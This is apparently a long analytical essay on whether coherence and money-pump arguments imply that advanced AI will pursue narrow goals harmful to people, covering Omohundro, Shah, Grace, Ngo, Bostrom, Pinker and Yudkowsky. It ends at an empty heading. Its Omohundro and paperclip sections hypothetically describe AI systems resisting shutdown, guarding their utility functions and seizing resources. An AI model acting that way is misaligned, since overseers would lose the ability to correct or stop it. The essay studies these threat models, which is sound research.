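### A concern for welfare inside the cycle

A topping-first machine has the same circular taste in pizza, but it will take a topping it prefers regardless of what happens to the town. It chooses based on whether the town thrives only when the options have the same topping.

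The machine starts with (A,1). A trader offers (C,0), and the machine accepts because it prefers mushroom to onion. It then accepts (B,0) because it prefers pineapple to mushroom, and (A,0) because it prefers onion to pineapple. It ends with the onion pizza it started with, but the town is in ruins, so it is worse off by its own preferences.

Its preferences form this cycle:

(A,1) → (A,0) → (B,0) → (C,0) → (A,1)

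The first arrow is the preference for a thriving town, and the other three are preferences between toppings. So this machine's concern for welfare is part of a cycle, although it is much weaker than the preferences around it.

Planning ahead would save the machine from this series of trades. It would foresee that taking pineapple leads to (A,0), refuse the second trade, and keep (C,0), which it prefers to (A,1). But *Money-Pump Arguments* contains a pump that also works on agents who plan ahead. In this version, the trader first offers to leave the machine alone with its onion pizza if it lets the town be ruined. If the machine refuses, the trader will offer pineapple with the town thriving, and if the machine refuses that too, mushroom with the town thriving.

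The machine reasons backward from the last offer, where it would accept mushroom because it prefers mushroom to onion. Refusing pineapple at the second offer would therefore leave it with mushroom, and it prefers pineapple, so it would accept. This means that refusing the first offer would leave it with pineapple and an intact town, (B,1), and it prefers onion and a ruined town, (A,0). It therefore accepts the first offer and lets the town be ruined at once, although it could have kept onion and an intact town, (A,1), by refusing all three offers.

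### Why the machine need not stop caring about the town

The wish for money plays the same role in an ordinary money pump. Gustafsson's book opens with a story, set in 1955, about a new professor who can choose a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers the higher rank when the pay differs by $500, but prefers the assistant professorship to the full one because it pays $1,000 more. The dean charges $20 for each of three swaps, after which the professor has the original contract and $60 less.

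The professor's preference for keeping the $60 is part of a cycle, as is the machine's preference for a thriving town. Nobody would advise the professor to stop wanting money. A more sensible response is to decide how much a step in rank is worth. If a step is worth $600, the full professorship is best, and if it is worth $400, the assistant professorship is. Either way, the professor still wants both money and rank.

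Becoming indifferent to the town wouldn't repair the topping-first machine's preferences anyway. If it becomes indifferent between (A,1) and (A,0) and changes nothing else, the arrows still lead from (A,0) through (B,0) and (C,0) to (A,1). The indifference adds an arrow from (A,1) back to (A,0), so there is still a cycle, with three strict preferences in it.

To keep those three preferences in a complete ordering, the machine would have to rank (A,0) strictly above (A,1), which means it would want the town ruined. AI Impacts mentions that an agent might react to a money pump in a similar way, by inferring that losing money is good because the loss is equivalent to a series of exchanges that are each good. But this machine would be incoherent even if it wanted the town ruined. It would still prefer mushroom to onion when the town was in ruins, so its preferences among (A,0), (B,0) and (C,0)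 would form a circle.

Becoming indifferent to the town would only stop the machine from counting the town's ruin as a loss. The trader could then demand money, electricity or anything else the machine still cared about. To stop counting those as losses too, the machine would have to stop caring about each of them in turn, and its preferences over toppings would still be circular.

One can also count the changes a repair needs. The topping-first machine ranks all fifteen pairs of outcomes, and twelve of these preferences are between different toppings. Those twelve divide into four triangles, with no preference in more than one:

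- (A,1) over (B,1) over (C,0) over (A,1)
- (A,1) over (B,0) over (C,1) over (A,1)
- (A,0) over (B,1) over (C,1) over (A,0)
- (A,0) over (B,0) over (C,0) over (A,0)

Each triangle is a cycle, so a repair has to change at least one preference in each. Four changes are enough. If the machine drops its preference for mushroom over onion in all four combinations of welfare, the remaining preferences give the ordering (A,1), (A,0), (B,1), (B,0), (C,1), (C,0), and it still prefers that the town thrive. Dropping a welfare preference as well would take at least five changes.

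A machine might care more about the strength of its preferences than their number. It could go through them from strongest to weakest, keeping each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already kept. If its weakest preference between toppings is for mushroom over onion, it keeps onion over pineapple and pineapple over mushroom, then rejects mushroom over onion. When it considers its preference about the town, the preferences it has kept don't form a chain from (A,0) back to (A,1), so it keeps its concern for welfare too.

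Under this rule, an agent drops a weak preference only when its stronger preferences together already imply the opposite. For example, suppose a machine strongly prefers (A,0) to (B,0) and (B,0) to (A,1), and weakly prefers (A,1) to (A,0). Working from the strongest preference down, it would drop its weak preference for the town to thrive. But its two strong preferences already imply that it would rather have an onion pizza with the town ruined than the same pizza with the town thriving.

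There is no standard way to make inconsistent preferences consistent. The pseudonymous writer niplav (2023) compared two methods on seven criteria and found that two of the criteria were incompatible. Gustafsson's argument doesn't establish which change the agent should make either. He writes that it targets the structure of the agent's preferences, and several different changes can fix that structure.

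### Cycles that come from having several values

A better argument for giving up some values is that having several can cause circular preferences. Bossert and Suzumura retell Howard Raiffa's story of Mr. Jones, whose preferences over three properties are circular. They suggest that he might have compared the properties two at a time on cost, space and location, and chosen the one that did better on more of these.

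| Property | Cost | Space | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | best | second | worst |
| B | second | worst | best |
| C | worst | best | second |

With these rankings, A beats B on cost and space, B beats C on cost and location, and C beats A on space and location. If Jones cared only about cost, he would rank A above B and B above C. An agent that ranks everything by one number can't have cyclic preferences, and an agent with one measurable value has that number without needing to combine several values.

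Jones could also get a single number while keeping all three of his values, by scoring each property on cost, space and location and adding the scores. If he ranked the properties by their totals, his preferences couldn't be circular either. His current method goes wrong because it counts how many criteria a property wins on and ignores how much it wins by.

### Gambles without cycles

Preferences can be free of cycles and still violate the independence axiom. In an example from *Money-Pump Arguments*, someone prefers $1 million for certain to a 50% chance of $3 million, because she doesn't want to risk getting nothing. She also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because she risks getting nothing either way and $3 million is the better prize.

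She can rank these four options without a cycle: a certain $1 million, a 50% chance of $3 million, a one-in-three chance of $3 million, and a two-in-three chance of $1 million. But a one-in-three chance of $3 million is the same as a two-in-three chance of a coin flip for $3 million. If she prefers the certain million to the coin flip, independence requires her to prefer a two-in-three chance of the million to a two-in-three chance of the flip, and she doesn't.

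Suppose she holds a ticket that gives her a two-in-three chance of getting the coin flip. If the ticket wins, a trader plans to offer her $1 million in place of the flip, and she knows she would accept. That would turn her ticket into a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which she likes less than a two-in-three chance of the flip, so she pays the trader a dollar not to make the offer. She could have kept both the ticket and the dollar by refusing the later offer.

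She would escape if she could resolve in advance to refuse and then stick to it. Gustafsson considers six accounts of how such resolve might work and rejects them all as replies to money-pump arguments. On one account, an agent that adopts a plan revises her preferences to fit it. He answers that if she has to adopt other preferences to avoid exploitation, her original ones still seem irrational.

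If she lost welfare instead of dollars in the trades, the fault would still lie in how she ranks gambles. She could correct that ranking without caring any less about welfare.

### How much a repair is worth

Gustafsson thinks that whether an agent is rational shouldn't depend on the situations it happens to face, so his argument only requires that a money pump be possible, and he doesn't claim that anyone is likely to meet one. But someone predicting what a machine will do needs to know how likely and how large the loss is.

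If avoiding exploitation is a machine's only reason to repair its preferences, the repair is worth no more to it than the loss it expects. A one-in-a-thousand chance of meeting a trader who takes $300 is an expected loss of 30 cents, and a machine that values every dollar equally shouldn't spend more than that to remove the risk. In Gustafsson's extended version of the pump for agents who plan ahead, the victim pays more than $1 million at the first step, which at the same odds is an expected loss of about $1,000. But the machine might spend less by refusing to deal with such traders, and then it could leave its preferences as they were.

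The loss also has to matter to the machine. Suppose a machine cares as little about people as the paperclip machine does, and its cyclic preferences let a trader take away a good year for everyone. The machine values that year at eight paperclips, so it would give up at most eight paperclips to prevent the loss. The enormous harm to people would not increase its incentive any further.

### Pressure without exploitation

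A machine can also come under pressure to change when nobody is exploiting it. For example, its makers might train it to be consistent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes how training a model to satisfy axioms of rational choice could do this. It draws on several results, including Afriat's theorem, by which a shopper's choices among bundles of goods on a budget can be explained as maximizing some utility function if and only if they satisfy the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference.

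That condition also rules out certain cycles. In a graph of a shopper's choices, an arrow runs from each bundle the shopper bought to every other bundle the shopper could have afforded at the time. The arrow is strict if the other bundle would have cost less. The choices satisfy the axiom when no cycle contains a strict arrow.

If training removes every violation, the model's choices fit some utility function, but its trainers haven't specified which one. A February 2026 version of *Revealed Rationality* warned that a consistent model's probabilities and utilities "could be terrible", so trainers would still need other signals to shape them. Consistency training could lead the topping-first machine to settle on a ranking of its toppings and keep its concern for the town, or it could equally produce a consistent machine with no such concern.

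Reflecting on its own values or competing with other agents might also change what a machine cares about. Neither requires anyone to exploit the machine, so even one that no trader could money-pump might stop caring about people in one of these ways.

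## How do arguments about AI get from coherence to a goal pursued in the world?

A coherent machine can go on caring about people, and repairing a preference cycle gives it no particular reason to stop. Yet people sometimes argue from coherence to a machine that takes the world's resources and leaves nothing for anyone else. Written out in full, the argument needs five steps:

1. Very capable agents will be coherent.
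2. Coherent agents are goal-directed, meaning that they reliably act to bring about certain states of the world across many circumstances.
3. Their goals concern the state of the world and are open-ended, so more resources always help.
4. Those goals are few and simple.
5. Human welfare is not among them.

The coherence theorems bear directly only on the claim that capable agents will be coherent. Establishing that claim also requires the premise that capable agents won't accept avoidable losses, and Thornley disputes that the theorems and this premise are enough.

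Each of the other four claims is false of some coherent machine. A robot that only twitches can be coherent without pursuing anything, for reasons given below. A controller that keeps one greenhouse at 20 degrees is goal-directed but has no use for a second greenhouse. A machine that maximizes a sum of a thousand terms has goals that are neither few nor simple. And a machine could have human welfare as its only goal. Arguments for these four claims therefore need support from outside the theorems.

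### Omohundro starts with goals

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives and expected them to appear unless somebody explicitly counteracted them.

In *AGI-08 Talk*, a ten-minute summary of the paper, Omohundro (2009) defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. The paper has a similar definition. So Omohundro assumed that the machine has goals and argued that it will become coherent, rather than deriving its goals from coherence.

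His argument for that begins with a preference cycle, which sends a driver from Memphis to Chicago to New York and back, wasting time and energy. Competition in markets and in nature corrects only the weaknesses that somebody is currently exploiting. A machine that can rewrite itself could look for all its weaknesses and remove those that don't take too many resources to fix. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes the same process as gradual, with systems becoming more rational as they improve themselves and approaching the ideal once they are powerful enough.

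Omohundro introduced the utility function for machines with more than one goal. If a chess robot should also play checkers, it has to decide which game to play, and a utility function lets it weigh one against the other. His main example was a robot that cares only about chess, which he compared to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". The example illustrates what a machine with one simple goal might do, but he didn't argue in the talk that advanced machines will have few or simple goals. The drives he described don't depend on that claim either. A robot that wants to play both games has just as much reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't play either when it's off.

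Omohundro's reason for expecting machines to want resources is that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more space, time, matter and free energy. There are exceptions. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible.

Goals that a machine can finish are a more ordinary exception. Suppose a machine gets a utility of 1 if there is a paperclip on a desk tomorrow and 0 otherwise, and it already has a 99.9% chance of success. All the resources in the world could add at most 0.001 to its expected utility. It might still take them if it wanted nothing else, but not if it also put a value of 0.01 on leaving people alone. A machine whose utility rises by 1 with every extra paperclip has no such limit on what it can gain. Both machines are coherent, so the claim that goals will be open-ended needs evidence about which goals machines will have.

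Omohundro said that a machine seeking resources doesn't particularly care who it hurts in getting them. That is true of the chess robot because its designers left people out of its goals. He treated this as something designers could change, and ended the talk by calling for systems that include human values.

One of the drives Omohundro described would even help a design that puts a small weight on human welfare. He argued that a machine will usually protect its utility function, because changing it could lead the machine to act against what it now wants. For example, a machine that loves books would not want to become one that burns them. A machine that gives human welfare a small weight has the same reason to protect that weight. Omohundro discussed a few exceptions, such as a machine that deletes part of its utility function to save storage, but it would do this only if it expected never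 to use that part, and he thought the case unlikely.

### Yudkowsky's hospital and fruit

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky also starts with what somebody already wants. In one example, Robert runs a hospital with a budget of $100 million and cares only about how many lives it saves. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three lives. A liver transplant for a five-year-old boy costs $1 million and saves one. If Robert pays for the transplant while turning down ten dialysis machines, he could save 29 more lives by spending the $1 million on the machines instead. To save as many lives as possible, he must act as if he had a consistent price for a life, except when an option costs more than what remains of his budget.

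Yudkowsky points out that logic doesn't require Robert to want this. Robert might care about one ten-year-old as much as about five 70-year-olds. Yudkowsky then uses an example with fruit to show what consistency still demands of someone who values several things. Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, so she has lost three apples and gained nothing.

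No single exchange rate between apples and oranges explains both of Alice's trades. The first makes sense only if she values an orange at four apples or more, and the second only if she values it at two or less. Like the professor who wanted both money and rank, she could fix this by settling on one rate.

Yudkowsky's only conclusion about AI in the essay is that a sufficiently advanced machine will by default look coherent to people. He doesn't argue that a machine's goals will be open-ended or few, or that they will leave people out. He writes that the theorem "says nothing about which things to value more than others", and there is no paperclip maximizer in the essay. He refers readers to other texts for the independence of goals from capability and for the strategies that capable agents tend to share.

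Some people nevertheless inferred more from coherence than either author had claimed. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, recalled in 2021 that he used to hear fairly often that principles of rationality require a superintelligent agent to care about something. He gave the example of a talk that leaves this impression. The speaker does mention that the machine's programmers gave it "objects of concern", but so briefly that the premise is easy to miss.

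### A robot that only twitches

Shah had set out to show that the inference fails in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). Suppose someone knows an agent's policy, meaning what it would do in every possible situation. Let h be the history of the world up to some moment and a an action the agent could take next. Then define

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

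The agent scores 1 at every step, and any other policy scores less.

Suppose a robot can twitch left, twitch right or keep still once a second, and its program makes it alternate between left and right, starting with left, whatever happens around it. U gives a sequence of movements one point for each second that matches the program. Over three seconds there are 27 possible sequences. The robot performs left, right, left, which scores 3, and the other 26 score less, so it maximizes U. Extending U to gambles by averaging the scores gives preferences that satisfy all four axioms, since every gamble again gets a real number.

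The recipe also works for an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with the letter A, or one that follows a list of randomly generated actions. Shah also notes that there is no particular way to exploit the twitching robot. It makes no trades, and it is hard to say what would count as a loss for it.

The robot is also harmless in ways that Omohundro's chess robot is not. If somebody reaches for its battery, it keeps twitching left and right, because its program makes it do that whatever happens. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), a reply to Shah, contrasts it with a robot whose goal is to twitch for as long as possible. The second robot would have a reason to guard its battery, though the two might look identical until someone tried to switch them off.

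Shah argues that a twitching robot could in principle be intelligent. It might contain an excellent model of the world and know how to bring about all sorts of outcomes, while nothing in that model affected its twitching. He agrees that nobody would build such a robot. But then the reason to expect goal-directed machines is a claim about what people will choose to build, and that claim has to be defended.

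Shah's construction also shows that a utility function can be slightly wrong without risking the catastrophe people commonly worry about. Suppose a utility function gives 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, and by mistake gives 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe. The worst result of that mistake is a stubbed toe. The catastrophes people have in mind come from mistakes about broad concepts, in machines that pursue those concepts as goals.

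His one concession was that he would usually expect goal-directed behavior from a machine that contains an explicit utility function and maximizes it, because a function has to be relatively simple for the machine to store it. *Rational agents have universal drives* predicts that self-improving systems will come to represent their utility functions explicitly, so the concession matters if that prediction is right.

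But "relatively simple" means simple compared with a list of the right action for every history. A machine that picks one of ten actions every second has 10⁶⁰ possible sequences of actions in one minute. A utility function that sums a thousand terms, including one for human welfare, is tiny by comparison, and a machine could easily store it. So Shah's concession doesn't suggest that the machine will have only a few goals.

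### Snapshots and histories

Coherence restricts an agent's behavior more or less depending on what counts as an outcome. If an outcome is the state of the world at one instant, Omohundro's driver has only wasted fuel on a round trip. If an outcome is a whole history, the driver may have wanted the round trip itself, and Thornley's buyer of ice cream may have wanted the sequence of trades.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, raised a related difficulty in 2019. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms concern an agent's preferences at a single moment, including preferences between gambles that nobody will ever offer it. An observer sees only what the agent does over time, and has to decide what the agent was choosing between before judging whether its behavior is coherent. One option is to treat every action as a choice between gambles over snapshots of the world, and to count the behavior as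 coherent if the preferences revealed are all consistent. Under that rule, a driver who pays to go in circles can fail the test.

Shah had already given two reasons not to assume that an AI's utility function depends only on the state of the world at a single moment. The theorems don't require such a function, and it would leave out some things that people care about. For instance, two histories can end in exactly the same state even though somebody broke a promise in only one of them. An agent that cares about keeping promises for their own sake needs a utility function that distinguishes between these histories. The claim that an AI's goals will concern the state of the world is therefore an additional assumption, and this assumption makes wasteful behavior recognizable from the outside.

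### Goals as a way of predicting behavior

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's construction but proposes a different test, under which a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to treat it as maximizing expected utility. For example, someone playing against a chess program could in principle predict its moves by working through its code by hand, but would do better to ask what they would play in its position if they were trying to win.

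The twitching robot fails this test. A short program that prints "twitch" over and over could predict its behavior. A program that models the whole world, computes the consequences of every possible twitch, and picks the one with the highest U would be longer and predict no better. Someone also has to know what the robot will do before they can write down U, so U doesn't help predict it.

This test connects coherence to prediction, since it separates utility functions that help an observer predict behavior from those that only redescribe past behavior. Shah replied that too many harmless systems pass the test for it to serve as an argument about danger. Many people without technical training have no better way to understand their laptop than to imagine that it wants something, but they needn't worry that it will take over the world. Another reader objected that the test doesn't help engineers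 assess a new design. To find out whether expected utility predicts the system well, they would first have to work out how it behaves, and by then they could see directly whether it deceives people.

The test also doesn't specify how many goals a machine must have. If a utility function with separate terms for paperclips and people best predicts what a machine does, that machine is as goal-directed as one best predicted by a utility function for paperclips alone.

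### Grace's reply

One of Grace's two objections to Shah, in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), was that he argued about what is logically possible, while people who worry about AI need to know what is likely. Coherence may make some sequences of behavior much more probable than others even if it rules none out.

Her other objection is that an agent's coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, so an observer can't make it coherent by inventing a utility function for it. She imagines a program called Assistant-Bot that buys things for its user. It offers to buy a gym membership at $5 a week, then agrees to an upgrade at $7 that adds morning classes, then accepts a discount of $1 a week for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 a week for an evening-only membership, when the original cost $5 and had no such restriction.

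Suppose that Assistant-Bot really wants its user to have money and a gym membership, preferably a better one, but weighs these differently from one comparison to the next. Then it is giving away money that it wants its user to keep, so it has a reason to make its weights consistent, even though an observer could explain all this by supposing that it loves agreeing to things. Similarly, if a robot's twitches came from conflicting urges, and it could notice and correct the conflict, it might stop twitching, even though U would have fitted its twitches perfectly.

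Grace compares this to two parked cars. In one, a couple are enjoying sitting together. In the other, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are standing still, but the second couple will probably sort out their disagreement and drive off.

She thinks becoming coherent will usually make an agent more goal-directed, because inconsistency wastes effort. A company that rotates between three chief executives with different plans may try to expand into textiles one week and to cut everything outside its main business the next. It would achieve more under any one of them.

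The waste in these cases comes from reversing direction, not simply from having more than one aim. Assistant-Bot could weigh its aims consistently and still want both a good gym and money for its user. Grace's argument therefore gives some reason to expect that machines with muddled goals will come to pursue them more effectively, but no reason to expect that they will have fewer goals.

She doesn't know how strong this force is, and points out that humans still make inconsistent choices between gambles after hundreds of thousands of years. The force may not act on every machine, either. AI Impacts notes that coherence arguments apply only to creatures with preferences that their own choices might thwart, and Shah's robot need not have any such preferences.

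### Ngo's objection

Ngo replied that Grace had left the main problem unsolved, because nobody has explained what it means for a real machine to be a coherent expected utility maximizer. If the definition refers only to behavior, Shah's construction makes everything a maximizer. Grace's definition also refers to what is inside the machine, but she doesn't say exactly what to look for there. In a footnote, she suggests that something inside a creature might count as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favor certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. Ngo objected that this again defines preferences by behavior.

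Her suggestion excludes the twitching robot if outcomes are snapshots, because the robot's twitches don't steer the world toward any particular state. If outcomes can be histories, her suggestion no longer excludes the robot, which reliably favors histories in which it twitches as programmed. Assistant-Bot avoids this problem only because Grace tells the reader its goal.

Ngo illustrated his point with video games. Characters in many games have health points and die when these run out. Someone could prove theorems about health points, for example that having more is always good. Real people also die if they suffer enough damage, but a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver by maximizing its health points would make little progress, because health points don't describe cells, tissues or anything else that makes a liver work.

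Another participant replied that a theorem showing doctors how to use such a number would be a great advance, even if nobody could define damage precisely. Ngo agreed that it could help doctors decide which patients to treat first, but not that it could guide the design of organs. He thought the same about utilities and goals. In his view, understanding a machine's goals requires some account of its concepts, instincts and desires, and of what each does in its thinking.

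The comparison seems to apply well to human welfare. A person trading with a machine may benefit from treating it as having consistent prices. But predicting whether it will go on caring about people requires knowing how it represents them and what makes it act on their behalf, and an expected utility formula doesn't contain that information.

### What Shah and Grace agree on

Shah and Grace disagree less than the titles of their posts suggest. Grace proposed distinguishing agents that weakly have goals from agents that strongly have them. An agent weakly has goals if its urges toward various outcomes come and go and conflict with each other, and strongly has them if it systematically pursues some of those outcomes. Shah and Grace both accept that coherence gives agents that weakly have goals a reason to become more like those that strongly have them, but neither claims to know how much difference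 this makes in practice.

Shah objected to the earlier inference, from intelligence to having any goals at all. He thought the argument from coherence worked if an agent already cared about things and those things were probably simple. On balance, he thought a superintelligent AI would care about something, but he didn't find this obvious and thought it depended on how people built the system. He doubted that "caring about things" accurately described expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists, or GPT-3, a language model released in 2020.

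### Was Yudkowsky's claim conditional?

Some readers defend Yudkowsky by saying that he never tried to derive goals from coherence. They read him as claiming that if an agent is trying to bring something about, and does so without waste, then expected utility is the right model of what it does. Shah's robot isn't a counterexample to this claim, because it isn't trying to bring anything about.

The wording of *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* largely supports them. In his most general statement, Yudkowsky starts with an agent that people can sensibly view as doing as well as possible at something, and concludes that it must put consistent relative values on the things it is trying to optimize. He says that Robert wants to save lives before asking whether Robert is consistent, and his argument about Alice depends on her wanting more fruit. One defender of the essay found that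 Yudkowsky is usually clear in each example about what the preferences are over.

The conditional claim still needs some qualification. EJT would deny that avoiding waste is enough, since an agent with preferential gaps can also avoid waste. More importantly, if the reader has to assume the agent's goals, someone arguing about AI risk can't also use the essay as a reason to think that a machine will have goals, let alone particular ones.

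Others who rely on coherence arguments also distinguish coherence from the pursuit of outcomes. One of them gave the example of a conservative field in physics. Moving an object around a loop in such a field takes no net energy, so every point can be given a number, called its potential, much as acyclic preferences allow someone to number outcomes from worst to best. Gravity near the ground works this way. A ball released from rest on a hillside moves toward lower ground, and an observer could treat height, with the sign reversed, as its utility function.

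But the ball doesn't pursue the bottom of the hill. If someone builds a wall across the slope, the ball comes to rest against it, even when a short detour would lead around it. A goal-directed machine would look for the detour. People have plenty of reasons to build such machines, and Shah treats their tendency to do so as a separate argument for expecting goal-directed AI. The goals of those machines then depend on how people design and train them.

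## Does the danger depend on the AI wanting only one thing?

The machine that values paperclips a great deal and people a little is a variation on a well-known example in which the machine values only paperclips. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence (an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field) whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. People now call such a machine a paperclip maximizer.

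Critics object that a highly intelligent machine wouldn't be fixated on a single goal. The usual reply is that a machine with a hundred goals would be just as dangerous if human welfare weren't one of them. That is correct, but the number of goals still matters, because a machine with more goals has more chances to end up with human welfare among them.

### What the example was for

Bostrom first used the paperclip example to show that artificial minds need not share human motives. Just before it, he described a superintelligence whose overriding goal is to serve humanity and which has no desire to revolt. Later in the paper, he used the paperclip example again to illustrate what could happen if well-meaning programmers made a big mistake in designing a machine's goals.

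For Bostrom, having one top goal could make a machine safer, depending on the goal. He recommended building a superintelligence with friendliness as its one clearly identified top goal, because it would then have a reason not to change that goal. He didn't argue that intelligent minds tend toward a single goal, and he thought people might not have a top goal at all, because evolution gave them many competing drives.

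Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry on Arbital, gave a more exact definition. The machine's utility is linear in the number of paperclips times the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. If paperclip number i lasts tᵢ seconds, then

U = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ

The machine values a thousand paperclips that last a year as much as one that lasts a thousand years. The billionth paperclip adds as much value as the first, so the machine always gains from having more.

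Yudkowsky used the example to illustrate two of the drives Omohundro described, since the machine would protect its utility function and seek resources. It would also take people apart to use their atoms, without hating them. The machine would do all of this even if it valued staples as well.

Another wiki entry, also titled *Paperclip maximizer*, says the example uses paperclips because nobody is likely to build a machine to fill the universe with them, and because they carry little emotional weight, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. Many readers took the story to be about a machine that was told to make paperclips and obeyed too well. AI researchers call this outer misalignment, because people specified the wrong goal. Yudkowsky has since said that he meant inner misalignment, in which people try to give the machine some other goal but its internal processes settle on one that looks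 arbitrary to them. A revised version of *Paperclip maximizer* uses "molecular squiggles" instead of paperclips, and traces the example to conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom around 2003.

### Pinker's objection

In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, which he adapted for Popular Science as *We're told to fear robots*, the psychologist Steven Pinker criticizes stories about dangerous AI for assuming that the AI pursues a single goal. In one, an AI floods a town while keeping the water behind a dam at the right level. In another, an AI turns the reachable universe into paperclips. He calls such stories self-refuting because they require people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to hand it control without testing it, and a machine that can rewire brains but can't work out what people meant. He writes that choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting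 goals "is intelligence", not an add-on that engineers might forget to install.

Pinker repeated the argument in nearly the same words in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019). He puts it more bluntly in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, where he calls a system that pursues one goal and is oblivious to every other "artificially stupid".

We can test his claim by giving the dam's controller two goals that conflict. Suppose it scores one point for every megawatt-hour of electricity and loses three for every centimeter the water is off its target level. It can choose among four rates of release:

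| Release | Electricity (MWh) | Distance from target (cm) | Score | Town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 | 0 | 30 | dry |
| Medium | 40 | 1 | 37 | dry |
| High | 50 | 2 | 44 | flooded |
| Very high | 55 | 5 | 40 | flooded |

The controller rejects both the option that generates the most electricity and the option that holds the water exactly at its target. It picks the high release as the best compromise between them, and this floods the town. If its scoring deducted ten points for flooding the town, the high release would score 34 and the controller would choose the medium one. It would be no better at balancing goals than before, but protecting the town would be one of those goals.

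Pinker could answer that the operators' own wishes are among the conflicting goals, and that an intelligent controller would know they didn't want a flood. He says that interpreting people's intentions in context is part of intelligence. That seems right, but knowing what people want gives a machine a reason to act only if it wants to do what they want. In the same article, Pinker himself calls goals "extraneous to the intelligence" and concludes that a very smart machine need not want to dominate anybody. By the same reasoning, it need not want to prevent a flood.

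The ArtsJournal passage also assumes that intelligence must be defined relative to goals. In a 2023 Harvard Gazette interview, *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?*, Pinker said there are "as many intelligences as there are goals and worlds". By that standard, a paperclip maximizer would be stupid only if it were bad at making paperclips.

His remaining argument is that engineers would never build such a machine and put it in charge, because they develop technology in small steps, design it to satisfy many conditions, and test and adjust it. This could be true regardless of what intelligence is. But it assumes that the conditions engineers design for become the machine's own goals, or that tests will show when they haven't. Inner misalignment is the case in which a machine ends up with goals its designers didn't choose.

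### Yudkowsky's reply

Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a different version of the charge in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay. He described the idea that AI models must be monomaniacally focused on one narrow goal as a hidden assumption. He objected that Anthropic's researchers had found models to be far more psychologically complex, with a wide range of humanlike motivations picked up from the human writing in their training data.

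Yudkowsky has responded in a short online post to critics who say the argument assumes an AI with only one goal. He compares them to people who hear an explanation of how burning jet fuel can bring down a skyscraper and complain that it leaves out relativity. He writes that he and others described a superintelligence that wants one thing because the mechanics are easier to explain that way. Such a machine compares actions by how many paperclips it expects from each. A machine with more goals would compare them by paperclips times 2, plus staples times 3, plus giant mechanical clocks times 1,000, and so on for a hundred more terms. He argues that the results would be the same and that the number of things the machine wants has "zero relevance to anything".

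According to Yudkowsky, the danger comes from the AI not wanting a universe full of sentient beings who enjoy their lives and care about one another. He considers it practically certain that an AI will lack this goal if nobody has controlled its goals, whether it has one, ten or a thousand of them.

He also argues that the same accusation could be made against people. People want many things, but none of them involves sorting dust into heaps with a prime number of specks in each. To a creature that cared only about such heaps, people would look single-mindedly focused on human concerns. It couldn't persuade them to care about its heaps, and the variety of things they do care about wouldn't help it.

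The dust heaps illustrate the logic well, since someone clearing a building site would destroy a prime-numbered heap without malice or even noticing, however many other things they valued. In the five-step argument from coherence to catastrophe, this reply drops the claim that the machine's goals are few and simple. The argument then depends more on the claim that those goals don't include human welfare. The dust heaps don't support that claim, because they show what happens to something an agent's goals leave out, but not how likely an AI's goals are to leave out people.

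One commenter thought Amodei had described the theory fairly, because a machine with a hundred simple terms in its utility function might still devote nearly all its resources to one of them. It would then behave single-mindedly even though it had many preferences. But the commenter objected that Amodei had called this single-mindedness an assumption, when other people had argued for it as a conclusion.

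Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had taken the same position in 2023. He wrote parables about why AI wouldn't develop human-like values by default. He told a critic of one of them that he had meant to show that complex goals wouldn't make an AI safe, and that monomania wasn't the issue.

### How complicated the goals might be

Ngo once asked Yudkowsky how likely it was that a misaligned superintelligence would mainly value tiny molecular squiggles. Yudkowsky said he had never considered the question and gave odds of about 1 to 3, or 25%. He added that he could be wrong by a factor of ten or even a hundred in either direction. Applied to the odds, a factor of ten gives a range of 3% to 77%, and a factor of a hundred gives 0.3% to 97%.

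He expected squiggles because he thought many goals amount to scoring a point for each object of some kind. A machine that wants as many points as possible will make each object as small as it can while still earning the point. He stressed that the rest of his argument doesn't depend on this guess. It would still hold if the objects were giant mechanical clocks, as long as they had no value even to someone with very broad sympathies.

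Ngo pointed out that clocks aren't very complicated either, and asked whether an AI's goals might be as complicated as a person's preferences about how to organize a civilization. Yudkowsky said it wouldn't shock him if they were far more complicated. He said training might create preferences in a machine much faster than evolution and experience create them in people. The machine might also keep a good share of them when it reflected on its values, though he thought this much less likely. Random detail might also enter the machine's way of reflecting early on and stay there.

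These answers fit his claim that the number of goals doesn't matter, and they count against the reading that he expects machines to have one simple goal. They also raise a difficulty for him, because if an AI might have more preferences than a person does, concern for people could be among them.

### More goals, more chances

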